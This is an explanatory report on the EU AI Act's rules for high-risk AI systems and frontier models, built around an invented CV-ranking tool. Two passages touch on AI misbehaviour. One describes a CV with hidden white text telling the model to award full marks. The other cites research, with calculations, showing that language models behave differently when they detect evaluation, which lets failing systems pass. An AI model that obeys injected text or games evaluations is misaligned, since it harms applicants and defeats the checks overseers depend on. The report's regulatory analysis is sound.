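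A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before release, give that documentation to authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this registration, but the legislature kept it and shortened the form. Providers no longer have to enter a summary of their reasons or the countries where they sell the system. The entry therefore shows which of the four conditions the provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks the system meets it. Entries for some police and migration systems aren't public.

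These duties make false claims riskier. Registering a doubtful system alerts the authorities to it. The authorities can then reclassify the system, require it to comply, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. But the duties don't ensure that anyone checks the claim before release. An authority with few staff might never ask for the provider's reasoning, and the shorter registration form makes it harder for journalists or applicants to spot a weak case and complain.

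Providers also have a simpler way to avoid these duties, which apply only if they accept that their system's use is on the list. A company that sells a general chatbot for "office tasks" can say that hiring is not part of its intended purpose, and then it has nothing to document or register under this rule. If an employer uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The original company must ordinarily give the employer documents and access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer could be responsible for proving the safety of software it can't inspect.

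More precise descriptions of purpose would help. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026), a philosophical analysis of the Act, recommends that providers report intended purposes in a form that others can test, including for systems that generate content. "Office tasks" would fail this standard, while "summarises meeting notes; refuses to compare job applicants" would come closer because an inspector could try it.

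Article 6(5) of the Act also required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 with practical examples of which systems are high-risk and which are not. The Commission missed that date. The July amendment kept the duty to publish them, although its preamble cited delayed guidance as one reason for giving companies more time. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish separate guidelines on how the AI Act's requirements fit with existing product laws.

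### Models classified by capability

Classifying AI by its use doesn't work well for a model that can write poems, screen job applicants and look for security flaws. According to the European Parliament's research service, the EU AI Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

The Act's highest category of model covers those with systemic risk. These risks come from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely through the products built on them, with serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model belongs in the category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

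A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which would put it over the threshold. With half the training text, the same model would need about 6 × 10^24 operations and stay below it.

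Training computation is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training finishes, when nobody can yet test what the model will do, but it is only a rough guide to capability. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, and they can train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Over time, a fixed threshold will therefore miss some dangerous models and cover others that are no longer among the most advanced.

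Under the Act, the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk after looking at other evidence, such as its test results, the kinds of input it handles and its number of users. It can also change the threshold. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. A provider that uses the exception for high-risk systems is in a stronger position, because its own view stands until an authority challenges it.

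The two classifications can apply to the same product. A CV sorter may be a high-risk system built on a model with systemic risk. The software firm is then responsible for how the sorter treats applicants, and the model's developer is responsible for the model's wider dangers. A small program trained on one company's old hiring records can also be high-risk, though it uses a tiny fraction of the computing power that such a model needs. A chatbot built on one of the world's most capable models may not be high-risk if its provider doesn't intend it for any listed use.

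## What must the provider of a high-risk system do before release?

The provider of a high-risk system must work out what harm the system could do, reduce that harm, test the result and document each step. This is the risk management system required by Article 9 of the AI Act. The surrounding articles cover the evidence the provider needs, such as good test data, and the internal organisation that produces it.

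Take a small software firm that plans to sell a tool that ranks applicants for office jobs. The tool reads each CV, uses another company's language model to score it against the job description, and gives recruiters a shortlist. The firm and all figures about it below are invented.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to list the questions that the provider of an AI recruitment tool would have to answer. They divided Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, which sets out the contents of the technical documentation, into 94 requirements and wrote 488 questions about them. One is what known risks the tool poses when people use it as intended. Another is which features of a candidate the developers assume will predict performance at work. The list gives a fair idea of the workload,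 but a firm can't use it to judge whether its answers are good enough.

### The steps of Article 9

Under the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the provider must first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when deployers use the system for its intended purpose. The hiring firm records that its tool might rank women lower because more of them have taken career breaks, might misjudge applicants with disabilities, and might do badly on translated CVs. It must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which matters if employers use it to choose apprentices. This step produces a list of hazards that notes who each one could harm and how.

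Article 9(3) limits the list to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. The provider doesn't have to deal with employers who pay badly, for example. Taken literally, this limit would also let a provider ignore a grave risk because nobody knows how to reduce it. That reading fits badly with the rest of the article, which calls for the provider to control risks it can't eliminate and to judge the system's overall residual risk.

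The provider then has to estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, both in intended use and in "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The latter means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The firm's instructions tell recruiters to look beyond the shortlist, but a recruiter with 400 applications and one free afternoon may well reject everyone who isn't on it unread. The firm therefore also has to estimate the harm if that happens. The file should contain each estimate and the evidence and assumptions behind it.

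In the next step, the provider adds what it learns from the system's use through post-market monitoring. A new product has no such data, so at first the provider can only record its plan for collecting them, along with the results of any real-world trial. Article 9 describes a continuous process, and the provider must revise the file when new data reveal a new risk.

The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then add controls where appropriate for the risks that remain. It must also give deployers information and, if they need it, training. If the firm could stop the model from penalising career breaks, it must do that rather than just print a warning. It also has to consider how measures affect one another, since hiding part of a CV from the model may reduce bias but also remove information needed to identify a good candidate. In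 the file, the firm should match each measure to a hazard and explain the choice.

Finally, the provider judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider needs test results to make this judgement. Article 9 requires testing before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance. Otherwise, the provider could look at the results and then choose thresholds that its system had met. Annex IV requires the provider to keep all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, so reports of failed tests stay in the file.

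### A failed test and a second attempt

The firm collects old applications for office jobs. Experienced recruiters judge which applicants were qualified without seeing their names, and the firm counts how many of the qualified ones the tool leaves off the shortlist.

Before the test, the firm sets two limits. The tool may miss at most 15% of qualified men and at most 15% of qualified women. To allow for chance, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two rates must also be under 5 percentage points. This interval is the range of gaps that fit the test results reasonably well.

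| Invented results | Limit set beforehand | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men missed | 15% | 45 of 500 (9%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Qualified women missed | 15% | 90 of 500 (18%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| Measured gap | – | 9 points | 2 points |
| Upper end of the interval for the gap | under 5 points | 13.2 points | 4.7 points |

The first version fails on both counts. The firm examines the applications that the tool missed and finds that the tool treats unbroken employment as a sign of quality, and so marks down people who took parental leave, most of them women. The firm replaces the employment dates in the model's input with each applicant's total years of relevant experience. It runs the second test on new applications, because a tool adjusted to fit one set of CVs will probably do better on that set than on others.

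The second version passes, partly because the firm doubled the size of the test. The margin of error for the gap is 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90/1,000 + 0.12 × 0.88/1,000), or about 2.7 points. This puts the upper end of the interval at 4.7 points. With only 500 men and 500 women, the same percentages would have given a margin of 3.9 points and an upper end of 5.9 points, and the tool would have failed.

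The Act doesn't say how to treat this uncertainty. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a cautious provider can use the upper end of such a range, while one that wants to avoid unnecessary work can use the lower end. Here the lower end is below zero, so the tool would appear to have no gap if the provider used it. An authority that sees only the word "passed" can't tell which end of the range the provider used.

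### Where the evidence comes from

Test results mean little if the test data are poor. Article 10 requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also examine them for biases. Applications to banks in one city may not show how the tool would treat applicants to a rural council. Punzi and colleagues ask who labelled the test data and whether the labelling drew on a variety of perspectives. In the example, if the recruiters who decided which applicants were qualified distrust career breaks, the tool could copy their bias and still pass.

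Checking for bias against ethnic minorities or people with disabilities may require data on ethnicity or health, which EU law specially protects. Article 4a, added in 2026, lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. According to the amendment's preamble, this permission takes effect before the high-risk duties so that providers can prepare.

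Before release, the provider must bring the evidence together in technical documentation. It must keep the documentation up to date, and it must keep it available to the authorities for ten years after release. The documentation covers the system's design, data, testing, known limits and risk management in enough detail for an authority to assess compliance. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to produce.

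The hiring firm will struggle with some of this because another company made the language model. Punzi and colleagues ask whether the provider can see the whole computation, including the parts that others perform. With a closed model, it can't. Model suppliers are only required to give firms that build on their models a high-level description, while the authorities can request a fuller account of training and design choices. The compulsory written agreement with the supplier may help, but a small firm has little bargaining power. The firm can still test the model from outside, for example by deleting one item at a time from a CV and seeing how the score changes.

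High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months in most cases. For the hiring tool, useful logs would show which version scored an applicant, what score it gave and whether the recruiter followed the ranking.

Article 14 on human oversight requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, avoid over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. These abilities don't protect an applicant whose CV no recruiter opens. The firm therefore adds a few randomly chosen lower-ranked applications to every shortlist, so that recruiters regularly see some of the people the tool would have excluded.

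The system must also withstand faults and attacks. An applicant could hide white text in a CV that instructs the language model to award full marks. The supplier could update the model overnight and change every score. Punzi and colleagues suggest that a provider show it has prepared for such changes through version control, fallback mechanisms and monitoring for unusual outputs.

These problems are worse for AI agents that screen CVs, rank candidates and email rejections without waiting for a recruiter. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. That seems right, because the provider's test results cover only the behaviour it examined, and the provider can't tell when those results no longer apply.

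Article 17 requires a quality management system with written policies and procedures for work such as design, testing, data management and incident reporting. It must also set out the responsibilities of managers and staff. For example, after the first failed test, a sales manager might want to raise the limit for missed applicants from 15% to 20%. A good procedure names the person who can change a limit and requires that person to record a reason. The demands vary with the company's size, and the 2026 amendment lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified version that was previously available only to the very smallest.

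### How much risk is acceptable?

Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't set a threshold or specify who decides. The provider therefore makes the first judgement about whether a tool that misses 12% of qualified women is good enough to sell.

The draft European standard on AI risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported in May that the Commission would also issue guidelines on the duties for high-risk systems.

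Schuett's *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. This is a sensible aim for the provider, but society has no settled view on how many qualified applicants software may overlook.

The Commission's original proposal for the Act was stricter and required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that this rule was unworkable because a provider can always add one more precaution. They cited the history of medical devices, where the Commission had insisted that manufacturers reduce risks as far as possible without regard to cost. The organisations that certified the devices then reported uncertainty about where manufacturers should stop. One piece of published advice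 told companies to keep their cost analysis in a separate document, so the rule had encouraged companies to hide how they traded safety against cost.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a standard of reasonableness, drawn largely from negligence law. It weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of a precaution and how it affects the activity's usefulness. To keep the standard cautious, they suggested the British safety test of "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may refuse a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

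Suppose that employers use the hiring tool on 100,000 qualified applicants a year, and that another month of development, costing €30,000, would reduce the share it misses by one percentage point. The tool would then miss about 1,000 fewer qualified people a year, at a cost of €30 each, counting only the first year. The firm would struggle to argue that this is grossly disproportionate. If the same work would help only ten people, the cost would be €3,000 each and the answer would be less clear. Requiring recruiters to read every CV in full might catch most of the tool's mistakes, but it would remove most of the reason for using the tool.

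Weighing risks against benefits can also count against release. Fraser and Bello y Villarino stress that a system may remain unacceptable even after its provider has done everything feasible to reduce risk, if its benefits don't justify the risk that remains. The hiring tool is naturally compared with recruiters working without it. If those recruiters miss 20% of qualified applicants, a tool that misses 11% looks like an improvement. If they miss 5%, saving the employer time is a weak reason to accept more than twice as many mistakes.

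One objection is that a reasonableness standard leaves a value judgement to a company that profits from a lenient answer. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that this objection has weight, but reply that the company makes such judgements under any rule, so the law should at least make it state its reasons. They also want doubts resolved in favour of caution, and guidance from regulators with political legitimacy. Their reply is persuasive as long as someone outside the company reads the reasons, because a cost-benefit analysis that stays in the provider's files does little to restrain the provider.

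Another possible answer is the "state of the art", which the Act requires providers to take into account. This works reasonably well as a minimum. If rival tools achieve a gap of 2 points between men and women, a firm with a gap of 9 points can't easily claim that it has done all that is technically feasible. The state of the art works less well as a definition of acceptable risk, because a whole industry can have low standards, and if the term means whatever leading companies do, commercial pressure can lower it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement in January 2023, under competition from OpenAI, that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted.

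Consulting the people affected could correct some of this. Applicants bear the tool's mistakes, while employers and the firm gain from its speed. An organisation of people with disabilities might also know of hazards the firm has missed. But consultation won't produce a single acceptable error rate, since applicants who benefit from the tool will disagree with those it harms, and the firm can choose whom to consult.

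The final Act adopted parts of several of these answers. Article 9 took the phrase "technically feasible" from the European Parliament's draft, but left out Parliament's requirement that a risk be "reasonably" judged acceptable and its call to involve outside experts and stakeholders where relevant. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "technically feasible" is too strict unless other wording softens it. Article 9 does soften it somewhat, by covering only risks that providers can "reasonably" reduce and calling for "appropriate and targeted" measures. A provider therefore has a good argument that it may consider cost, but it can't be sure a court will agree.

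### Can a provider score harm to a right?

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, which is hard to apply to fundamental rights. As Gasiola and colleagues explain, a violation of privacy may leave no visible trace, and its severity depends partly on how the victim experiences it. If the hiring tool leaves a qualified applicant off the shortlist, the applicant may never find out. There is also no obvious unit for comparing lost privacy with lost free speech. When the Commission assessed the Act's likely effects, it concluded that it couldn't put a monetary value on the effects on fundamental rights.

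Supporters of scoring can reply that courts already measure such harms when they have to. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. Courts also compare how seriously each right is affected when they balance one right against another. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* proposes a scoring method called FRIAct, which uses a questionnaire and a matrix of severity and probability to give the system a score for each right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

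Such scores can look more exact than they are. Suppose a provider rates probability and severity as low, medium or high, assigns these levels 1, 2 and 3, and multiplies the two numbers. A harm of high probability and low severity scores 3, while one of low probability and medium severity scores 2. If the provider numbers the severity levels 1, 10 and 100 instead, the same harms score 3 and 10, and their order reverses. The ratings show only which level is higher, not by how much, so the result of multiplying them depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

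Multiplying probability by severity can give a catastrophic but very unlikely harm a low score, even when the numbers are good. Gasiola and colleagues therefore recommend that the provider first rank harms by how deeply they interfere with a right, and only then consider probability. They argue that the Act already works this way, since it bans some practices and lists others as high-risk mainly because of how serious the harm would be. They also cite Malgieri and Santos (2025), *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, in support. Someone still has to decide which harms are grave under this approach.

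Rotolo, Ferrigno and colleagues (2025) propose a qualitative method instead of a score. The assessor examines how the system would be used, identifies the rights in conflict and asks whether the interference with one is proportionate to the protection of another. The conclusion can change when new facts emerge. This method is closer to how a court would reason, but two honest assessors could reach different conclusions, and most software firms employ few people who can do such an analysis. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and found that many of those who develop, sell or use high-risk AI don't know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically.

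The most defensible approach for the hiring firm is to measure the harms it can count and justify its judgment of the rest in words. It can count wrongly excluded applicants, but it has to choose the right scale, because, as Gasiola and colleagues note, a harm may look improbable in one interaction and almost certain over a year. If 100,000 qualified women a year pass through the tool, an error rate 2 percentage points higher than the men's wrongly excludes about 2,000 more of them, even though the gap sounds small to a single applicant. The firm then has to explain why that is tolerable, and calling the risk acceptable under the AI Act would not make the gap lawful under anti-discrimination law.

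### Should the firm release the tool?

The second test met both limits, and the random additions to each shortlist should catch some of the remaining mistakes. The firm has no good results for translated CVs, but it can deal with that hazard by limiting the tool's intended purpose to CVs in their original language and adding a check that rejects translated ones.

Disability is harder to assess because the second test included only 20 qualified applicants who had disclosed one. The tool missed none of them, so the firm could record a miss rate of zero. But if the true rate were 14%, a sample of 20 would still show no misses about one time in twenty, so the test can't rule out that the tool treats these applicants worse than others. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a provider that equates "never observed" with "impossible" has a reason to collect less data. They call this kind of manoeuvre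 "risk hacking". The firm can't solve the problem by narrowing the tool's purpose, because people with disabilities apply for every kind of office job.

The firm decides not to release the tool yet. It will take 1,000 CVs from qualified applicants, add a line to each that reveals a disability, such as membership of a wheelchair basketball team, and compare the scores with and without the line. This test needs no new health data and might take a week. If the scores differ by less than a limit that the firm again sets beforehand, it can reasonably judge the residual risk acceptable and release the tool. A less careful provider could have recorded the zero in its file and released the tool at once, and an authority would have discovered the weakness only by asking how many people the figure was based on.

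## Who checks a high-risk system before it is sold or used?

Before the hiring firm sells its tool, nobody outside the firm has to ask how many disabled applicants its test included. The AI Act assigns hiring software to "internal control", a conformity assessment that the provider carries out on its own system. Notified bodies, the independent assessors, examine a much smaller group. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an annotated copy of the rule on conformity assessment, divides the work as follows:

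| High-risk system | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Usually a notified body, under the product's own law |

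### How a provider checks itself

Under the European Union's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), the provider checks its own AI system in three steps. It first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, data and accuracy. Finally, it verifies that the AI system's design and development process and its post-market monitoring match the documentation.

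At the hiring firm, someone would compare the procedure for changing test limits with Article 17, check the file against each requirement, and confirm that the team ran the tests the file describes. Annex VI doesn't require that person to be independent of the developers. The firm doesn't have to send the file to anyone or wait for a reply, so it could start selling within days of finishing the assessment. It could also hire an outside auditor, but it would still have to do its own assessment.

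### How a notified body checks a system

The biometric group covers remote identification, sorting people into categories by their biometric data, and emotion recognition, so it includes the software that reads shoppers' reactions from their faces. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out what the software's provider would have to do.

The provider chooses a notified body and submits its quality management documents, the technical documentation for each system they cover, and a written declaration that it has not filed the same application with another body. The declaration stops a provider from applying to several bodies at once and keeping the most favorable decision. But after a refusal, the provider could presumably revise its application and try another body.

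The notified body decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17 and gives its reasons. The provider also applies to have the AI system itself assessed. The notified body examines the technical documentation and, where necessary for its task, gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can demand more evidence or tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's don't satisfy it. For the shop software, for example, it might film volunteers of different ages and backgrounds and compare the results.

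A notified body can get access to the trained model only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying compliance and made a reasoned request. This restriction protects trade secrets, but it probably means assessors will judge most models by their documents and outputs.

If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate, which may carry conditions. Otherwise, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail. A provider whose training data failed the requirements has to retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body audits the quality management system periodically and may test the AI system again. The provider must report any planned change that could affect compliance.

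If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that requires assessment by a notified body, the market surveillance authority does the assessment instead.

### AI inside regulated products

A company that makes a medical device or a toy may already need an outside assessment under the law covering that product. The AI Act adds its requirements to that assessment, so that two organisations don't have to examine the same product.

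Some of the older procedures suit AI better than others. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps which procedures apply to which products. Its authors work for Germany's accreditation body, which vets assessors. Most EU product laws draw on eight standard procedures. In some combinations, an outside body examines a specimen of the product but never audits the manufacturer's quality management system. That may be enough for a plastic toy, since every copy should match the specimen. Jacobs and colleagues argue that it is not enough for AI whose behaviour changes or is hard to predict, because safety then depends on how the company responds when the system does something unexpected.

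The European Union's 2026 amendment largely addresses this objection. The Commission had proposed adding an assessment of the quality management system but dropping the rules on examining and testing the AI itself. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would replace one gap with another. The final text requires both the assessment and the examination and testing of the AI, along with periodic audits.

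Jacobs and colleagues found a gap in the law on medical devices that the AI Act did not close. Most custom-made devices need no outside assessment, even in classes where other devices do. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product needs such an assessment, so the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to the AI in these devices either. One example they give is custom-made software that informs treatment decisions which could cause a patient's death.

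The amendment also settled which procedure applies when a system is a regulated product and also has a listed use. Ranking emergency patients by urgency is a listed use, so the provider of software that does this would normally carry out its own assessment of the software. If the software is also a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the medical device procedure applies.

### Who may act as an assessor

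A notified body that already certifies medical devices or lifts needs a further designation for AI. The amendment lets it submit a single application and undergo a unified assessment where the product law provides for one. A body that works under several product laws needs to apply only once for its AI designation.

Bodies designated under product laws may already assess AI in those products if the authorities have checked that they meet certain AI Act requirements, including those on independence and technical competence. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. The article doesn't specify what happens to a body that applies in time but is still waiting on that date, though the preamble describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. The duties for AI in products start on 2 August 2028, so if the preamble is followed, a body still waiting could lose the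 power to certify AI in the last six months before that deadline, when manufacturers are likely to need it most.

Under the new Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for assessing some high-risk systems before release. These systems need an outside assessment and fall under the Office's supervision, either because a company built them on its own general-purpose model or because they are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Most will probably be biometric, since the other listed uses need no outside assessment and regulated products are excluded from the group built on a company's own model. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and is paid directly by the provider. Providers apply to the Commission, so they probably can't choose their own assessor.

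### From the assessment to the market

After either kind of assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. Article 47 of the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), makes the provider responsible for the system's compliance once it signs. The provider must keep the declaration for ten years after the system's release.

The provider then attaches the CE marking, which also appears on toys and kettles. Software sold digitally can carry a digital version that users can easily find in its interface. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears next to the marking. If a hiring tool has no number, a buyer can infer that the provider assessed it alone, although few buyers are likely to know this.

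Providers of systems with listed uses must also register themselves and the system in an EU database before release. The public entry includes the system's purpose, its instructions for use and any certificate, but not the technical documentation or test reports. Systems for policing and migration go into a section of the database that is closed to the public, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. AI that is high-risk only because it is in a regulated product does not have to be registered in the database.

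Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority can allow a system onto the market before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. After a flood, for instance, it might let an emergency service use new software that sorts calls by urgency. The permission covers one country for a limited time while the assessment continues. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the requirements. Other member states and the Commission then have 15 days to object.

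In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without permission and request it during or after use. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard the results, but this does not undo any arrest already made because of them. AI in regulated products instead follows the emergency rules in the relevant product law.

### Are the standards and assessors ready?

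The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the only harmonised standard in place by October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from two European standards bodies, announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its official listing to 14 October 2026. Since then, a provider that follows the standard has been presumed to meet Article 17.

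The table combines this with Nannini and colleagues' list of drafts and the European Parliament's October report that the remaining standards were still in development.

| Subject | Standard | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and officially listed |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
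| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | In development |

The standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. To save time, they decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts as soon as they passed a vote at the public consultation stage. Official listing of EN 18286 came about eleven weeks after the July announcement. If the others are published at the end of December and listing takes as long, providers would have them by mid-March 2027, more than eight months before the duties for listed uses begin.

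The one finished standard covers the company rather than the product. It can help the hiring firm show that it has a sound procedure for changing a test limit, but not that missing 12% of qualified women is acceptable. An older certificate under the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 may not help. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the AI Office found that standard not fully aligned with the Act, so it is not part of the harmonised set.

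Providers of high-risk biometric systems may assess their own systems through internal control only if they have applied standards or EU specifications that cover the requirements for the system itself. EN 18286 does not cover those requirements, and the standards that would are missing. Without such standards or specifications, every one of these providers would need a notified body.

There seems to be no published total of the bodies designated under the AI Act so far. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) noted that the rules on notified bodies were among those due to apply early. They took effect in August 2025, but nearly a year later the amendment's preamble still cited delays in setting up national assessment frameworks. The amendment also introduced a list of codes that applicants must use to specify which systems they want to assess. A body that wants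 to certify the shop software would probably need the codes for emotion recognition and for systems that process images and video. Agentic AI falls under a separate code for emerging technologies.

The standard that would guide assessors, prEN 18285, is also unfinished. According to VDE, a German engineering association, it would set out the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence needed for each requirement. Until it is ready, two notified bodies could reasonably ask for different evidence about the same system.

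### Is self-assessment a real check?

A provider that assesses its own system also wants to sell it, chose the test limits, and employs the people who check its technical documentation against the law. Jacobs and colleagues add that under internal control the provider checks its quality management system only once, whereas a notified body carries out later audits. A company could therefore write good procedures for the assessment and ignore them six months later.

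One argument for self-assessment is that the provider remains liable. It signs a declaration of responsibility, and an authority can demand its technical file and fine it for breaches. Jacobs and colleagues add that the CE marking doesn't protect a company from product liability claims. If the technical file described a test that never took place, that file would be evidence against the company.

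This should deter a company that expects someone to read its file, but an authority can read only some of the files. Internal control is therefore better understood as a duty to prepare evidence for a possible later check. It still has some value, because a firm that has to write down its test results may notice a problem it would otherwise have missed, as the hiring firm did.

A notified body would probably have asked about the 20 disabled applicants and could have demanded a larger test. But it has its own conflict of interest, because it works under contract for the company it assesses. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this arrangement.

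The Act's preamble cites certifiers' current experience and the different nature of the risks as reasons to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can later extend it to hiring and the other listed uses, unless the Parliament or the member states object. It must consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity and how well internal control has worked, which will be hard to judge if authorities examine few files.

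### What a certificate doesn't show

A certificate or declaration records a judgement about a system at one time. Ferrario describes the assessment as setting a baseline for deciding later whether an updated system is still the same one. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) argues that a claim of compliance should state a failure rate, the mix of situations it covers, the level of statistical confidence and an expiry date. He says the Act's assessment provides no confidence level, no expiry date and no limit on the share of approved systems that may turn out to be unacceptable.

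Article 44 of the EU AI Act limits a notified body's certificate to four years for the high-risk uses the Act lists and five for regulated products, after which the system needs a reassessment. Most listed uses rely on self-assessment instead, which has no such limit. The Act also requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy, but not the margin of error.

One of deVadoss's calculations shows why the missing numbers matter. Suppose a system is allowed to fail in at most 5% of cases. It fails 2% of the time for most people but 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of users. A test on 400 randomly chosen cases would include about four from that group, and the system would have an 85% chance of passing. With 1,600 cases it would pass almost every time, because a larger test measures the overall failure rate more precisely and that rate is below 5%. To have an 80% chance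 of approving a system that does work for the group, the assessor would need 312 cases from the group, or about 31,200 randomly chosen cases. An assessor who can recruit members of the group directly needs far fewer cases in total.

In research that deVadoss cites, language models behaved differently when they inferred that they were being evaluated. He calculates how this could affect the testing of a system that fails 6% of the time in real use, again with a limit of 5%. If the system can't detect a test, it passes about 0.2% of the time. If it detects every test case and fails 60% less often on those, it passes 74% of the time.

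deVadoss's remedy is for an auditor to select cases from real use at random, keep the selection secret, and judge the results afterwards. That would be difficult before release, when the only real use is a trial. It also requires someone to decide whether each output was a failure, and experienced recruiters may disagree about who was qualified. All his figures come from calculations and simulations, not tests of real AI, so they show how an assessment could go wrong but not how often it will.

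### Should standards bodies settle questions about rights?

CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and their standards may have to turn broad legal words into measurements. For bias, that can involve choosing what equality means. Suppose that 400 men and 400 women apply for jobs, and 100 of the men and 50 of the women are qualified. A tool that shortlists 90% of the qualified people in each group, and nobody else, selects 90 men and 45 women. It passes a test that requires equal miss rates but fails one that requires the same share of each group to be shortlisted. Critics can fairly object that a technical committee has no democratic mandate to choose between these tests. The public also can't easily follow the debate, because the working drafts are confidential before public consultation, as Nannini and colleagues explain.

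Defenders can point to several safeguards. The Commission requests the standards, decides whether to list them, and can list one with restrictions. Consumers have some representation. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC, a European consumer organisation, with contributing to the quality management standard from the beginning. Following a standard is voluntary, although a biometric provider that departs from one must pay for an assessment by a notified body.

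The standards may not settle the hardest choices anyway. The draft on risk management lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. If the bias standard likewise doesn't specify a measure of fairness, the hiring firm will choose between the two tests itself, and no outsider will have to approve that choice before the tool goes on sale.

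## How is it decided whether a frontier model may be released?

The company that develops a frontier model decides for itself whether the model is safe enough to release, much as the hiring firm does with its tool. No notified body examines the model first, and no EU official has to approve it. But safety is harder to judge for a frontier model. The hiring firm can test its tool on the kind of applications employers will give it, whereas a frontier model may write software, explain chemistry and operate other programs for millions of people. Some of the harms that most worry its developer have also never happened.

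### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include most frontier models. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke unwanted behaviour. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against theft and attack.

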